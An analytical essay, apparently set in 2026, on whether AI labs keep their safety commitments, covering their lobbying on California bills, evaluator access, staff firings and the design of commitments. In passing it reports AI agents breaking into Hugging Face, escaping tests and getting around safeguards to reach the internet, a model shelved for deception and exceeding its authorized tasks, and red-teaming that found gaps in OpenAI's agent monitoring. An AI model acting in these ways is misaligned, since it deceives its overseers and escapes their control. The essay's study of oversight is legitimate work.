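Labs can also resist enforcement earlier, while legislators are still writing the rules. Their letters about bills are useful evidence because they are dated and legislators can change a bill in response, which lets outsiders see whether a lab drops an objection once legislators have met it. But a lab can support a law on paper while giving up little, so it also helps to look at what it has given up for the principles it describes to legislators.

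### How two labs responded to SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, much like the safety frameworks several labs already had. The early version would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let the state sue for large penalties before a model had harmed anyone.

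On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told a committee chair in the State Assembly that it didn't support SB 1047 as it stood. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it listed, and said it "may or may not" do so if they made only some. Wiener amended the bill about three weeks later. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for a group that backed the bill, goes through the changes. This episode is the closest thing to a natural experiment on a lab's objections, because outsiders can compare what Anthropic asked for, what it got and what it did next.

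| What Anthropic asked for | What the amendments did | Did they meet the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Limited civil penalties to violations that cause harm or an imminent risk, but still let the Attorney General seek court orders earlier | Mostly |
| Make the quality of a protocol count in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care | Added this | Yes |
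| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave its main duties to another agency | Partly |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Removed them | Yes |
| Remove penalties for perjury | Removed them | Yes |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Eased some duties concerning contractors | Mostly not |
| Remove identity checks on big customers of cloud providers | Kept them | No |
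| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Kept the shorter deadline | No |

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but wasn't certain. The shift in Anthropic's position roughly matched the changes to the bill. Anthropic never asked Newsom to sign, so the letter is weaker evidence than an endorsement would have been. Still, a lab that only wanted to defeat the bill could have pointed to its unmet requests and stayed opposed.

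One could also suspect that Anthropic used the prospect of its support to get a weaker bill and then held most of that support back. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, lists looser legal liability among the changes Anthropic recommended. Instead of penalties before a catastrophe, Anthropic wanted a developer to share liability if a poor safety protocol contributed to one. That is a real burden for a lab to volunteer for. But no company can pay more than it owns, so the threat of a later lawsuit is least effective at deterring the worst disasters, which the bill was meant to prevent.

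Anthropic said it opposed early enforcement because nobody yet knew which practices worked, and because applying its own framework to its first product launch had uncovered many ambiguities. Its later trouble with ambiguous thresholds supports this argument, although a lab that wanted to avoid lawsuits could have made the same one.

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom, and opposed the amended bill. OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with biological and nuclear threats, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His reply was mostly accurate, although OpenAI did object to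 giving enforcement to the Attorney General and a state board, without proposing a better arrangement. Wiener could not have satisfied OpenAI by amending the bill, because its complaint was that the bill was a state law.

OpenAI's objections may still have been sincere. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Congress also said the amended bill had "substantial problems", and ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had sent Wiener letters of concern. Anthropic told Newsom that these risks might in theory be best handled at the federal level. But it thought Congress probably wouldn't act in time, and it differed from OpenAI on what to do in that case.

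OpenAI's letter offered no solution to that problem. It endorsed three federal bills, which it said would support a government AI safety institute, give researchers computing resources and improve AI education. None of that would require a lab to do anything about its models. More than two years later, federal legislation has "largely stalled", according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Anthropic's forecast was correct, and OpenAI's preferred alternative would have left labs without binding rules in the meantime.

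### SB 53 and OpenAI's change of position

Wiener's next bill was SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. The resulting law looks a lot like the one Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, including the 15-day reporting deadline and the freedom for labs to write their own frameworks. But it omits the liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal.

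Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while it was still a bill, saying that it preferred federal rules but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It had told Newsom much the same a year earlier. The bill required little change from Anthropic, which already did most of what it called for. In its endorsement, Anthropic contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of an earlier bill, SB 1047, though it had told Newsom that SB 1047's protocols were "flexible policies" whose details were up to each company. The harsher description fits the original version of SB 1047 better than the amended one.

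OpenAI opposed SB 53. Then, on August 21, 2026, exactly two years after its letter against SB 1047, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, which developers would have to monitor for signs of serious incidents. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major lab to ask for changes to the law. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state had decided that the Hugging Face incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily.

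There is some evidence that OpenAI learned from the incident. It asked for a rule that would have applied to its own most embarrassing failure and would apply to another like it. But it defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not cover an agent that takes over another company's spare computers without touching anything confidential, or one that deceives its own developer. A company that had drawn a general lesson would probably want a wider definition, so OpenAI's choice could also mean that it was mainly trying to repair its reputation.

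OpenAI had also published a proposal for a federal framework in June, two months before it wrote to California. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research group, found that the proposal covered overriding state laws far more fully than how to measure risks, define thresholds or set up institutions to assess models. If Congress overrode state laws on frontier AI, the tougher California rule might never take effect. OpenAI could reasonably reply that California should protect people until Congress does, but Anthropic took that position in 2024 and OpenAI rejected it.

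Both motives probably mattered. To show that it learned something, OpenAI could support a broader definition if California legislators propose one, and it could ask Congress to leave the stronger state rule in place.

### Overriding state law, and political money

Labs disagree most about preemption, the power of Congress to override state laws. In 2025 Amodei opposed a Republican proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him as arguing that without a federal plan, the proposal would bring the "worst of both worlds", with no state action and no national policy.

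In June 2026, eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law, and that obeying a federal law shouldn't protect a company from liability under state law. Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for "surgical" preemption, limited to the safety functions that the federal law covered. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that by November Amodei wanted any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Companies usually ask for fewer overlapping rules, so a company that asks to face more of them is giving something up, provided the law passes.

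A bill already in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, could test these positions. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes it as a comprehensive frontier safety bill. Its sponsors are Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had tried for months to find a Democratic partner for a bill overriding state laws. Because the bill combines safety rules with preemption of state laws, the amendments a lab asks for will show which of the two it values more.

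Labs and their executives have also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that wants one national framework instead of separate state laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. (Both figures date from before the main part of the 2026 campaign.)

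Political donations are expensive, but a lab seeking favorable rules has as much reason to make them as a lab seeking safe ones, so they are better evidence of which rules a donor wants than of why. Brockman's donation was also personal, so it doesn't commit OpenAI. It is consistent with the essay he and Altman published in November 2026, which called for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, because someone can want strict national rules and no state rules. If Congress doesn't pass strict national rules, however, the practical result of opposing state laws is that nobody regulates the labs.

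### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law for frontier labs. It would have five main elements:

- risk assessments each time a company begins training a new frontier model or using one internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents
- mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organizations that they license
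- evaluators inside each lab, with roughly the access that employees have
- a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a lab may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones
- a block on training or releasing models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security

The last proposal resembles the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February, except that the government would enforce it against every lab. If Anthropic really dropped its commitment because a lab achieves little by stopping alone, it should support a rule that stops its rivals too. It now does, and this is one of the better pieces of evidence that Anthropic was sincere about its reason.

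Anthropic's support for the plan would be better evidence if Congress were about to vote on it. Until a bill is close to passing, the company can support strict rules without having to follow them. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Stanton expects the political climate to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, but the White House may still resist.

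The plan also goes well beyond what Anthropic supported in 2024, when it wanted the state to keep out of the content of safety protocols. But it told Newsom that prescriptive rules could make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once the industry had better-established practices. The timing fits, but the condition was less clearly met, because Anthropic was still describing its tests as ambiguous in February 2026. In an essay that June, Amodei said that evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable", above all because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. That is a believable reason to want stricter rules sooner, though it isn't the one Anthropic had named in advance.

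David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, for example by keeping out competitors. In September, Sacks had asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He also suggested that month, in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

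The usual version of the capture charge is that large companies can afford lawyers and auditors and small ones can't. Anthropic's June framework largely avoids this. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development, and only models above a certain size. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies. (Legislators could lower the thresholds later, of course.)

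A less familiar version of the regulatory capture charge is harder to dismiss. If the government slows every frontier lab by the same amount, the labs tend to stay in the same order, which helps whichever lab is ahead, and Anthropic is at or near the front. But a waiting period for significantly more capable models restricts the leader first and gives the others time to catch up. Anthropic would therefore gain from some of its proposals and lose from others, so the capture charge can't explain all of them.

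Sacks is right that a lab can slow down without permission, but its rivals wouldn't have to follow, and it could change its mind at any time.

### Good reasons to oppose a safety law

A lab can reasonably oppose a state safety law because it would conflict with other states' laws. If fifty states each set their own reporting deadlines and definitions of an incident, complying would take up the time of people who could be working on safety. So far the state laws seem to overlap more than they conflict. Anthropic points out that California and New York already require the same basic disclosures, and a company can usually satisfy both laws by following the stricter one. Laws would conflict if one state required something that another prohibited, or if two states required incompatible tests. A lab that opposes a law on these grounds should be able to name the conflicting provisions.

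Weak measurement is probably the labs' best reason for resisting enforcement, because tests written into law can go out of date. Anthropic made this point about SB 1047, and the Institute for Security and Technology's criticism of OpenAI's framework shows that the problem remains. But this is an argument against fixed tests and rigid thresholds, not against requiring labs to report incidents, tell the truth about their safeguards or admit inspectors. If anything, officials need inspectors more when they can't rely on tests.

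Laws can also harm smaller companies. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in AI start-ups, told Wiener that SB 1047 would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in a competitive industry. Few start-ups could spend $100 million training a model, and the August amendments exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model. A start-up could still have suffered indirectly if a large company had stopped giving away its models because it feared liability. This concern is fair, but legislators could have addressed it by narrowing liability for open models.

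The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) combined several of these arguments, saying the bill was premature and duplicated federal efforts. Outsiders can ask whether a lab's preferred remedy fits its complaint. A lab worried about bad tests might ask for rules that officials can update, and one worried about start-ups might ask for a higher threshold. A lab that wants the whole bill to fail should explain why smaller changes wouldn't be enough.

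### Anthropic's training delay

In the same November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

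The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland expects a larger effect from another Anthropic experiment, in which the company waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept this up while AI took over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

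Those estimates measure the benefit to the world, but costly-signal theory depends on what the delay costs Anthropic, which could be larger. Releasing the next model six weeks late could lose Anthropic any extra revenue the model would have earned in that time, and perhaps some customers to a rival. But Anthropic can use the same computers to improve or run its existing models in the meantime, and if its research hardly slows, it may make up some of the lost time. The delay plausibly cost a lot of money, but only a little relative to the company's size.

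The timing also reduced what Anthropic gave up by delaying training. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had raised $81 billion in its stock offering eleven days before announcing the delay. The announcement therefore couldn't lower the price at which it sold those shares. A lab also gives up less by slowing down when a main rival has just done the same, and OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around safeguards to reach the internet.

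No outsider has publicly confirmed that Anthropic had a training run ready to start in November. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and be calling a normal gap between runs a pause. Another thought an employee would expose such a trick. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could check, if their access covers training schedules. Investors could also sue if the company's statement about the pause proved materially false, now that Anthropic is public.

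Anthropic's delay is some evidence that it will accept a loss for safety, but an insincere lab could also have afforded that loss, and a purely commercial one might have made the same decision. Better security protects Anthropic's most valuable property from thieves, and a better-aligned model is easier to sell. The delay also came shortly before a new Congress that is likely to be interested in regulating AI.

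### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI gave up something more visible when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

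OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If that model replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, the company lost between a few weeks and two months of sales from a newer model, along with part of what it had spent on training, though it could probably reuse much of the work. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but only OpenAI and anyone it gave access to could confirm that the test results were the reason.

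Shelving the model also made business sense. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI was under investigation in California over agents that had escaped from its tests, and a second scandal could have been ruinous. A lab acting only out of self-interest might well have made the same choice.

The decision is better evidence about OpenAI's procedures than about its motives. Many organizations have safety reviews that never stop anything, but OpenAI's review led it to cancel a planned launch. The decision would have been more impressive if the model had been one customers would have liked and the danger had fallen mostly on other people.

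### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best documented of these cases. The company sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can keep a company's products out of work done by the military and its contractors. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A month earlier, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

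The direct loss was probably modest for a company of Anthropic's size. Its 2025 Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 0.25% of what it later raised in its stock offering. The indirect losses could be much larger, since defense contractors may avoid Claude and other government agencies may follow the Pentagon's lead. Anthropic also antagonized the government it was asking to regulate its industry. Judges, lawyers and journalists have examined the dispute, so readers can confirm that it happened without relying on the company's word.

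Anthropic had selfish reasons to act as it did. Many of its researchers joined because of its principles and might have left if it had given in, and some customers may prefer a supplier that refuses to help with surveillance. It may also have expected a milder response, and consequences a company didn't foresee are weaker evidence of its priorities than ones it knowingly accepted. Even so, few companies would choose a public fight with the American military to advertise themselves, and Anthropic kept fighting in court after the consequences were clear.

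The dispute is therefore better evidence than the training delay that Anthropic acts on principle, but it concerns a different kind of promise. Anthropic held to limits on what a customer could do with its models. A pause commitment would require Anthropic to limit itself while its competitors carried on, and a company that holds firm on limits for its customers can still loosen the limits on itself.

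## Evidence from employees and evaluators with inside access

OpenAI holds the logs and messages that would show whether it watched its agents closely or skipped a step in rating a model. Employees can see some of them, and so can outside evaluators whom the company lets in. These people observe a lab's practices directly, while everyone else infers them from documents, releases and lobbying. But each sees only part of the lab, and most have something to lose by speaking freely.

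### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to METR, the nonprofit that compared labs' safety frameworks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Six METR employees now have Anthropic's equipment, space in its offices, and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

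METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions within categories defined in advance, and it decides what belongs in each category. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures as examples. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. If Anthropic applied a category too broadly to hide bad news, METR could therefore tell readers about the misuse but couldn't disclose the news itself.

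METR has published three reviews of Anthropic since the announcement, but none seems to have been on these terms.

| | October 20 review | Two November 5 reviews | Terms announced October 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | The internal report, scores of unreleased models, training metrics, interviews with researchers | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see |
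| What Anthropic could remove | Any part, or the whole review | Any non-public information | Only information in the agreed categories |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its main assessment | No review yet |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had the weakest formal rights when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, yet Anthropic redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. They had also seen much less. Evaluators with deeper access learn more of what a company wants to keep secret, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a lab is.

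The main November review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa's summary, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

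METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Brinsa reports that in the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of its research. In the private version, its best estimate was also slightly below double, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also said it was "plausible" that the pace had more than doubled. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out this doubt, and nobody without access to the private version could have noticed. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish the private wording, which it had the right to redact.

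METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold in the company's own rules. Outsiders would want this kind of finding from an inspector, since it casts doubt on the lab's judgment on a specific point without implying that disaster was near.

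However, readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the main assessment. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. Anthropic's reason fits its fear of a race, but the same information would also help competitors take its customers. Brinsa notes that METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and that METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

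Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this reliance is a problem even with a good evaluator. An accountant can verify a company's books because the profession has settled what the books should contain. There is no such agreement on how to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system, and labs rarely make claims about it precise enough to verify or refute. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, other researchers can't find mistakes in their methods or work out better standards. This argument seems right for questions like how fast research is accelerating, but it applies less to simple facts that a trustworthy witness can report, such as whether a lab ran a test before a release.

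### What METR found at OpenAI

METR has inspected OpenAI as well. Its *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents. They found several gaps. They also learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. (In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success.)

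OpenAI has since written, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This looks like recoupling, because OpenAI had presented monitoring as one of its safeguards and extended it after two outsiders found that it covered less than it should.

OpenAI would have had good reasons to extend its monitoring even without METR's inspection, so the inspection may not have been the only cause. The testers examined the system as it stood on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and by October California was investigating the company. The description of the new coverage also comes from OpenAI itself. Someone would have to test the system again to learn whether the monitoring now catches what it should, since a lab can watch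 every run and still miss the important things.

Even so, the review is better evidence about OpenAI's monitoring than the claims in California's lawsuit, because the reviewers had tested the system themselves. The review doesn't establish whether OpenAI misled anyone. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks on some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities there too.

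### The dismissals and resignations of autumn 2026

OpenAI announced thirteen days before METR published its review of the company's monitoring that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job.

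The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company has forbidden. To judge between them, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, whether OpenAI's rules clearly covered it, and whether the company had tolerated the same thing from others.

The dismissals could make inside evidence scarcer, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who hear that colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with METR will probably tell METR less. OpenAI could limit the damage by telling its staff and the public exactly what employees may share with evaluators.

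The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. So people who agree that the danger is serious can disagree about whether to keep working at a lab. Coxon's resignation is a sign of how strongly some staff feel, but outsiders learn little from it about whether Anthropic follows its own policy.

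David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson was unusually well placed to know how OpenAI writes these reports, so his explanation of why the recent ones didn't give the risk tiers that the Midas Project looked for would be valuable evidence. His claim that the culture is "broken" is much harder to check, and colleagues can sincerely disagree about it.

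### Who can speak safely

SB 53, whose text is in AGORA, gives some insiders legal protection. A frontier lab may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

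Critics object that this covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That leaves out contractors, as well as an engineer on a product team who sees a colleague skip a safeguard. The vetoed SB 1047 would have protected employees more generally, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on severe risks. California's general whistleblower law partly fills the gap for employees, because it protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the government, and breaking a published safety framework is now against the law. But it doesn't protect an engineer who reports something dangerous that breaks no rule.

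SB 53's whistleblower protections also cover only disclosures to certain recipients, and outside evaluators and journalists aren't among them. If OpenAI fired Korbak over messages to METR, the protections probably wouldn't apply to those messages. METR's people inside Anthropic aren't Anthropic employees, so what they can safely reveal depends mainly on their agreement with the company.

Non-disparagement agreements can silence former employees, who promise not to criticize the company, often in return for money. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index criticized Meta for using one. OpenAI's agreements caused a scandal in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and OpenAI released most former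 employees from the agreements. SB 53 would now stop a lab from using such an agreement to block a covered employee's report to the Attorney General, but not from using one to prevent public criticism. If few former employees criticize a lab, outsiders should therefore find out what they signed before concluding that they were satisfied.

### What insiders stand to gain or lose

People who resign in protest are a self-selected group, and a lab with thousands of employees will always have some who are unhappy, so several resignations in one autumn don't show what the typical employee thinks. Some people who leave also join competitors or campaign groups and so gain new reasons to criticize. But many still own stock in the company, so criticizing it publicly can cost them money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement even though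 he believed he would forfeit equity worth most of his family's wealth. His willingness to give up that much money is evidence that he was sincere, though a sincere person can still be wrong about the company.

Those who stay may own stock too, and at Anthropic they can now see its price every day. They also want to believe their work does good. Their testimony is most useful when it goes against their interests, as when Anthropic's Drake Thomas conceded that employees had made the old pause commitment sound firmer than it was. If the most worried employees leave, as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), labs will have fewer people who would notice a broken promise and object.

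Insiders can also be unreliable without being biased in anyone's favor. In informal polls reported by Brinsa, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated about a twofold increase in the company's rate of progress. Staff were judging their speed on their own tasks, and a researcher who sets up experiments much faster may still have to wait for them to run.

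Evaluators have a different problem, because they need companies to give them access again. Money seems to matter less. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the current arrangement, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). In August METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it acknowledges on its website that labs have provided "access and tokens" (free use of their models), which it uses in its research and engineering.

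Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without human permission, but couldn't have made them hard to shut down. None of the four companies had a right to approve the report. But any participant could have withdrawn without METR telling the public, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and left. METR also wrote that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though these might have been the most useful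 part for someone choosing which lab to trust.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them, and METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it worked in a research center that also hosted some lab staff. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

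Gyges is right that METR couldn't stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous. But an evaluator that can't restrain a lab can still produce good evidence about it, and METR has published findings that were probably unwelcome to both Anthropic and OpenAI. The objection applies better to Anthropic's comparison of its evaluators with the examiners regulators place inside large banks. A bank can't end its examination because it dislikes the examiner's report, and the regulator can penalize the bank. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

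## Which commitment designs narrow the gap

Anthropic controls METR's access and can end it. Most safety promises have a similar weakness, because the lab that makes the promise also interprets it, amends it and decides what follows a breach. A stronger design gives at least one of those powers to someone else.

Rost uses a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens that helps compare commitment designs. To hold an organization accountable, outsiders need information about what it did, a competent body that can make it explain itself, and a way to impose consequences. Most of the labs' voluntary promises provide some information but no such body and no consequences.

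| Design | Gap it mainly narrows | Evidence for it | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise trigger | Policy-practice | Indirect | The lab meets the number and misses the danger |
| Public goals that the lab grades itself | Policy-practice | Weak | The lab sets easy goals |
| Promise conditional on rivals | Neither directly, but it makes promises cheaper to keep | Mostly theory | Every lab waits for the others |
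| Notice or outside consent for amendments | Policy-practice | Little so far | A bad rule survives too long |
| Independent audit | Policy-practice, and means-ends if auditors test the safeguards | Good in other industries | The lab picks a lenient auditor or a narrow scope |
| Outside body for disputed wording | Policy-practice | Some, from finance and social media | Its members have a stake in the answer |
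| Forfeitable bond | Policy-practice | Mixed, from mining | The sum is too small or isn't really there |
| Legal penalty | Policy-practice | Good where inspectors are active | The fine is small, or labs write vaguer promises |

Nearly all of these designs help make a lab follow its written policy. Only an audit that attacks the safeguards does much to help when a lab follows its policy but the policy doesn't work.

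### Precise triggers and self-graded goals

A trigger is precise if people who disagree about AI can agree on whether a lab has reached it. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their White House promises, then recommended that each commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommended fitting commitments to each company's business. A lab that gives away its model weights, for instance, needs to run its checks before release, because it can't withdraw the model afterwards.

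xAI's limit on dishonest answers was precise enough for outsiders to check, but a lab that picks the test and knows the cutoff can train toward the cutoff. An evaluator can make this harder by keeping the questions secret and changing them for each model. Readers then have to trust the evaluator that the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

Public goals put less pressure on a lab. Anthropic wrote that falling short of its Frontier Safety Roadmap would "reflect poorly" on the company, according to Williams and Freund, and that is the only penalty. The chemical companies in Responsible Care also graded themselves, and their emissions fell no faster than before. Goals are still useful as a record if the lab keeps the missed and abandoned ones on its published list. A simple improvement would be to have someone outside the lab grade its progress.

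### Promises that depend on rivals

Competitor clauses let several labs lower their safeguards when a rival does. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at comparable cost. Williams and Freund want other labs to copy this promise because it could start a race to the top. However, Anthropic judges both the evidence and the cost, and a rival may keep its best defenses secret.

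Labs could also make a joint promise that takes effect once enough of them have signed. Treaties often work like this, but a threshold set too high can keep them from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries, and it is still not in force because several have refused. Similarly, if a joint pause commitment required every frontier lab to sign, the least careful lab could block it. Requiring only most of the leading labs to sign would be safer, but it would leave out the labs that people worry about most.

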